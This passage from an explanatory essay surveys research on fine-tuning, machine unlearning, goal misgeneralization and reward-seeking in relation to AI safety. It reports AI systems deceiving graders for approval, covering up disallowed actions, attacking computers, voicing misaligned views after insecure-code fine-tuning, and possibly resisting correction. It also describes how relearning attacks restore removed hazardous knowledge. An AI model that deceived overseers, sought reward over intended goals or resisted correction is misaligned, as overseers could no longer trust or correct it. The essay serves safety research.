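Jain and colleagues began with transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into a network's parameters, so the researchers know what the network computes. One program counted how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They fine-tuned the network to count the letter *b* instead. In some runs, the number of *b*s in the fine-tuning strings always exceeded the number of *a*s by a fixed amount, so the network could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding that amount. The network then computes g(f(x)), where f is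 the old capability and g is a small addition that they call a wrapper.

They repeated the test with small language models that had learned to count letters in strings generated by a formal grammar. Models that had rarely been trained to count *b*s before fine-tuning tended to use the shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model made it worse at the new task but restored its ability to count *a*s, so fine-tuning had not erased that ability. Models with more prior training on *b*s learned to count them properly, provided that the shortcut did not work on every training string.

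A third set of models wrote simple children's stories in the style of a dataset called TinyStories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. With one of these methods, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% within 30 training steps. A comparison model that had never seen twists went from 12% to 31%. Its initial 12% suggests that the automatic classifier sometimes detected twists where there were none. Models trained by every method relearned twists faster than the comparison model learned them, but the comparison model had largely caught up after 3,000 steps.

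Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". This conclusion applies to fine-tuning as they define it, with learning rates well below those of the original training. As in the earlier paper, a larger rate sometimes changed the computation. The compiled network stopped attending to the letter *a*, but only when the data contained no shortcut. The settings are artificial. Four of the eight authors had also worked on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but they cite two studies by other groups from about the same time that reached similar conclusions.

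### Unlearning and distance

If fine-tuning leaves old capabilities in place, it should also be hard to make a network forget particular training examples. Making a network forget them is called machine unlearning, and its original purpose was to protect privacy. Ideally, it would produce the same network as retraining from scratch without those examples, but retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed approximations that take less.

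In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Krueger, tested these approximations on image networks small enough to retrain for comparison. In one experiment, the networks had to forget 500 unusual pictures of planes from CIFAR-10. The researchers used unusual pictures because a network classifies typical planes correctly whether or not it was trained on them.

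A retrained network got just under half of the forgotten pictures right. Several unlearning methods came close to this figure and so appeared to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks briefly on only the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, but hardly changed for the retrained network.

The loss landscape partly matched what Lubana and colleagues would predict. A loss barrier separated the retrained network from the original, while networks from the most vulnerable methods were still linearly connected to the original. But the distance between the old and new parameters better predicted whether the network would relearn the forgotten pictures. An adapted version of CBFT produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved the parameters relatively little, and it resisted relearning less than methods that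 increased the distance directly. A barrier therefore does not guarantee that the old information is gone. The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Large language models

In large language models, too, knowledge that developers have tried to remove often comes back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in these models, concludes that a common family of methods suppresses knowledge without erasing it. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), even fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data can restore hazardous knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. This explanation resembles the wrapper idea.

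It is less clear that distance explains which changes last. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), the method that changed the parameters most was also the most resistant to relearning, as Siddiqui and colleagues would expect, but that comparison covers only three methods. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Distance Is Not Enough*. Across 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models, the correlation between distance and how much knowledge came back was only −0.36. The correlation was −0.78 when they instead measured whether the changes fell on parameters that matter more for the unwanted knowledge than for the rest. This measure still did better than distance when they excluded the unlearning method they had designed around the same idea. However, it is much better at telling targeted changes from diffuse ones than at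 ranking the diffuse ones. It makes sense that distance alone is a poor guide, since random damage can also move a model a long way without removing anything in particular.

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied mode connectivity to unlearned language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most unlearning methods produced models with no smooth linear path to a retrained model. Cheng and Amiri use the original conjecture to infer that these methods work differently from retraining. They also infer that negative preference optimization, the one method with a smooth path, shares its mechanism with retraining. This second inference requires the conjecture's converse, which they treat as established by Lubana and colleagues.

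Their results suggest that models joined by a smooth path can still differ greatly in what they reveal about their training data. Along one such path between two unlearned models, measures of forgetting and of retained knowledge barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100.

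## The argument that AI safety needs a theory of generalization

Davies and colleagues end their paper on grokking by arguing that developers may need to be certain a model is safe before they scale it past the point where they can still control it. Because it is hard to predict how a network will behave on out-of-distribution inputs, they say this certainty may require "a robust theory of generalization and learning". In an appendix they add that such a theory could help predict when a network will acquire a capability or a behaviour, and would probably do more for safety than for dangerous capabilities.

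They have a broad theory in mind. They call a system transparent if people can find out what process led to a particular output, and well understood if there is a general account of why it works and how it changes with training time, model size and data. They call the search for such accounts the science of deep learning.

### Certainty before scaling

A developer can retrain a faulty image classifier after its release, once someone notices the errors, but may not get a second chance with a system that can resist correction. In his thesis, Krueger compares such a system to an antisocial person who behaves well only for fear of punishment. If that person became much more intelligent, they might find ways to do harm undetected, and their earlier good behaviour would have given no warning. He calls a system "apparently aligned" if it works well enough to seem useful but has critical faults that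 nobody has noticed, perhaps because they are rare or slow to show. He argues that even if a developer had solved the problem of telling an AI system what to do, it would be irresponsible to deploy a powerful system without good grounds for believing the problem was solved.

One could object that no branch of engineering offers certainty, and that capabilities don't arrive all at once. Developers can test each model before they train the next and correct faults while mistakes still do little harm. Recent events partly fit this account. Lindsey (2026) reports for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Researchers were able to investigate these incidents afterwards.

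But testing step by step works only if tests of one model help predict how the next will behave. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), no longer treats such tests as its main work. It wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Lindsey adds that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

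The premise seems sound if "certain" means something like "much more confident than testing alone can make us". It is less clear that a theory would provide this confidence. Researchers can only check a theory on models they can control, so they would be extrapolating when they relied on it for models they can't. A theory would still be worth having if it extrapolated better than raw test results do. Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking offers some precedent on a very small scale, since it correctly predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it.

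### Human, sub-human and super-human concepts

As in the example of the cow on the beach, we cannot tell from a high test score which concepts a network uses. In his thesis, Krueger asks whether those concepts will be human, sub-human or super-human.

Researchers have long hoped that neural networks would learn human concepts. They reason that our concepts are natural kinds, sensible ways of dividing up the world that any good learner would discover. Krueger grants that this is partly true, but points to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that mislead a network but not a person. Some of these alterations correspond to genuine regularities in the data, which the network has learned and people don't use.

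A network with sub-human concepts has missed the factors that underlie its data. Krueger cites a systematic study by Schott and colleagues in which a wide variety of deep learning methods failed to identify such factors reliably in out-of-distribution images, even though the methods had been given the correct values in training. Super-human concepts would be better than ours and possibly unintelligible to us. A system that had them might recommend an action and tell us that we couldn't understand the reasons.

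Krueger considers super-human concepts more dangerous than sub-human ones, although they are an advantage for anyone who only wants capable AI, because a system that has them could outwit the people trying to check it. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is better evidence than a test score, but it is also ambiguous, because when a person and an AI system disagree about a strange input, it isn't obvious which has generalized badly.

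### Capable agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of a particularly worrying way to fail out of distribution. It studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Krueger joined the project after its first public version and proposed the formal definition and one of the experiments.

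In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is called "goal misgeneralization".

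The definition has to separate this from plain incompetence. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. In one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. In the other, it comes from a device, d, that follows a fixed policy with no goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The η terms are prior probabilities of the various reward functions and devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing path came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a path that failed through incompetence. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the method is currently more useful for clarifying the concept of goal misgeneralization than for detecting it.

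Another experiment shows how hard it is to guess what goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way).

The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to get the coin. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

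A sceptic might reply that the agent did nothing wrong, since its training levels never showed whether the reward was for the coin or for the right-hand end, and that better data largely solved the problem without a theory. When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

But that remedy requires someone to know which two features to separate, and it sometimes takes more variation. In the experiment Krueger proposed, the reward was a piece of cheese placed somewhere within a region in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Greater capability doesn't necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a biased estimate of reward. If the model improves but the estimate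 doesn't, the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

These agents were small and were trained only on their games. Large language models learn from human writing and have many human concepts, which might make such failures less likely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws it did not disclose. On questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

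Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and could not fully explain it. The model seems to have learned the bad intent that a person might read into the examples and generalized from that, so this doesn't look like a case of sub-human concepts. Krueger had noted a similar possibility in his thesis, that an AI system could understand what people mean and still not "care". Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence than the coin example that AI safety needs a theory of generalization, because the surprising behaviour was so far from the training task that a developer checking the code the model wrote would not have found it.

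### Predicting what training will produce

Davies and colleagues give two examples of what a theory might do. Developers might want a system that can perform a difficult feat of engineering but can't model humans, so that it can't manipulate them. They would need to know when training is about to produce the ability to model humans. Or developers might train a system to seek its operator's short-term approval. They would want to know in advance whether it will start deceiving the operator for a higher approval score once it can.

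The pattern-learning model can't do either task because its numbers are set by hand. The closest current work studies how reinforcement learning changes language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can trace a misaligned trait to its cause. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. This matters for the approval example because a system that seeks a high score has an incentive to deceive whoever awards it.

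*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the level of the trait in an individual, w is the individual's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. A trait that is correlated with having more offspring becomes more common, whether or not it causes the higher number. In a simulation of reinforcement learning, where reward takes the place of offspring, traits correlated with high-quality actions became more common and traits negatively correlated with them became rarer. These changes closely matched the equation.

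Tracking a change with the equation is easier than forecasting it, though, because someone has to measure the covariance at each step and the equation doesn't determine what it will be later. In the simulation, a trait that no action displays can't spread or decline, however well it would be rewarded. Deception is such a trait in the approval example, where the system can't yet deceive anyone. A theory of this kind might help developers see that a rare bad habit is about to become common, but it is less suited to predicting new ones.

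*Physics of RL* comes closer to a forecast. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. When initial probability and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking dominates from those where it doesn't. It isn't known whether real models follow such a simple rule, and experimental results on when reward-seeking appears are still inconsistent. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught each that its grader's preferences differed from those of its users or developers. The later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement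 learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project done during a training course, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But the kind of theory Davies and colleagues hope for would have let us predict which of the two models would change.

### Would a theory speed up dangerous AI?

Davies and colleagues say their research could speed up progress in dangerous capabilities, which they call "a major drawback of this line of research". They defend it by arguing that people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better than they do now, but that building it safely is harder and will likely need a more robust theory. They therefore expect advances in the science to matter more for safety than for capabilities, though they describe this argument as speculative and possibly wrong.

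Events since 2022 support the claim about capabilities. Companies have built far more powerful models while researchers were still disagreeing about why a two-layer network groks. But this doesn't establish the conclusion, because developers who can manage without a theory might still make faster progress with one.

Davies and colleagues list scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, as an example of the science of deep learning. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used such laws to show that the large language models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. The finding made capable models cheaper to train. Few if any results in the same field seem to have done as much for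 safety.

Work aimed at safety can have this effect too. Krueger endorses differential technological development, Nick Bostrom's proposal to advance technologies that reduce risk faster than those that increase it, but admits that a given project's overall effect is hard to estimate. Better alignment techniques let AI systems take on tasks that are difficult to specify, so a small improvement might turn a system that nobody would use into one that appears to work but has hidden faults. Krueger answers that progress becomes much safer if people can tell real alignment from apparent alignment. By that standard, a theory that shows where a trained model will fail is more valuable than one that shows how to train it efficiently. Davies and colleagues don't distinguish between the two in their argument.

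### Cars, elephants and reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability offers another way to gain confidence in a model. Its practitioners try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a particular network, whereas a theory of generalization would cover networks in general. Davies and colleagues thought a better science of deep learning might lead to better interpretability tools. Krueger, however, has been one of the more outspoken sceptics of mechanistic interpretability.

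In 2022 Krueger published an argument that he called hand-wavy and said had taken him about an hour to write. He compared a deep network to a healthy elephant, and a system designed from understandable parts, which don't yet work well enough, to a broken-down car. Someone who wants a safe vehicle could repair the car, or study the elephant until they could make it behave predictably. Krueger argued that if simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour, it should be easier to build them into a system deliberately than to extract them from a network. If there are no such principles, he argued, interpretability is unlikely to produce safe and competitive systems either.

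John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denied that we have a car and compared what we do have to two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises. On this view, people study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry they would need to build an engine. Krueger replied that this makes interpretability harder, because we must then use its tools to learn those principles as well.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that the argument worked only against complete reverse engineering. He said we don't need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger suspected that we probably do need to know this. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said that people might be able to recognize the parts of a network and how they fit together without being able to design and assemble them, which large-scale training does better.

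Krueger soon softened the contrast between engineering and reverse engineering, describing them in a follow-up as two routes to the same goal. Reverse engineering starts with advanced systems that nobody understands well, while engineering starts with less advanced systems that are well understood, and researchers can do both. He still thought the main obstacle to either approach was our limited ability to comprehend an explanation of something so complex. He added that a deployed system may rely on resources outside itself, as people do when they write notes, so understanding the network alone would not be enough.

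The field has since moved away from the ambition he criticized. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was shifting from ambitious reverse engineering to directly useful problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that it once aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

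Krueger was right to doubt that full explanations were close, but Greenblatt's reply has also held up, because partial understanding has had uses. Neither team switched to designing understandable systems from scratch, and the leading models are still deep networks. Anthropic's new priorities also include basic research on how models generalize, so the two approaches that Davies and colleagues distinguished now overlap.

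### The limits of technical research

Krueger doesn't think this research alone can make advanced AI safe. In the thesis, he wrote that he did not expect enough theoretical or experimental evidence of safety for highly advanced systems "any time soon", and that it might be prudent to delay their deployment significantly. He acknowledged that delay could hold back the better health and faster scientific progress such systems might bring.

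He also described a problem that would remain even if alignment were solved. He compared a world in which each person suddenly has an AI system that does exactly what they want to one in which everyone wakes up a million times smarter. Institutions that now restrain destructive competition might collapse as people found ways around them, and someone ambitious might seize power. A perfect theory of generalization would not prevent this. Krueger saw technical work and global coordination as complementary, because a ban on dangerous AI systems is easier to enforce when fewer kinds of system are dangerous.

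In a January 2023 interview on The Inside View, Krueger went further, saying that researchers cannot solve alignment to the standard that existential safety requires. If he is right, the demand for certainty before scaling is a reason not to scale. He later founded Evitable, an organization that supports a moratorium on advanced AI.
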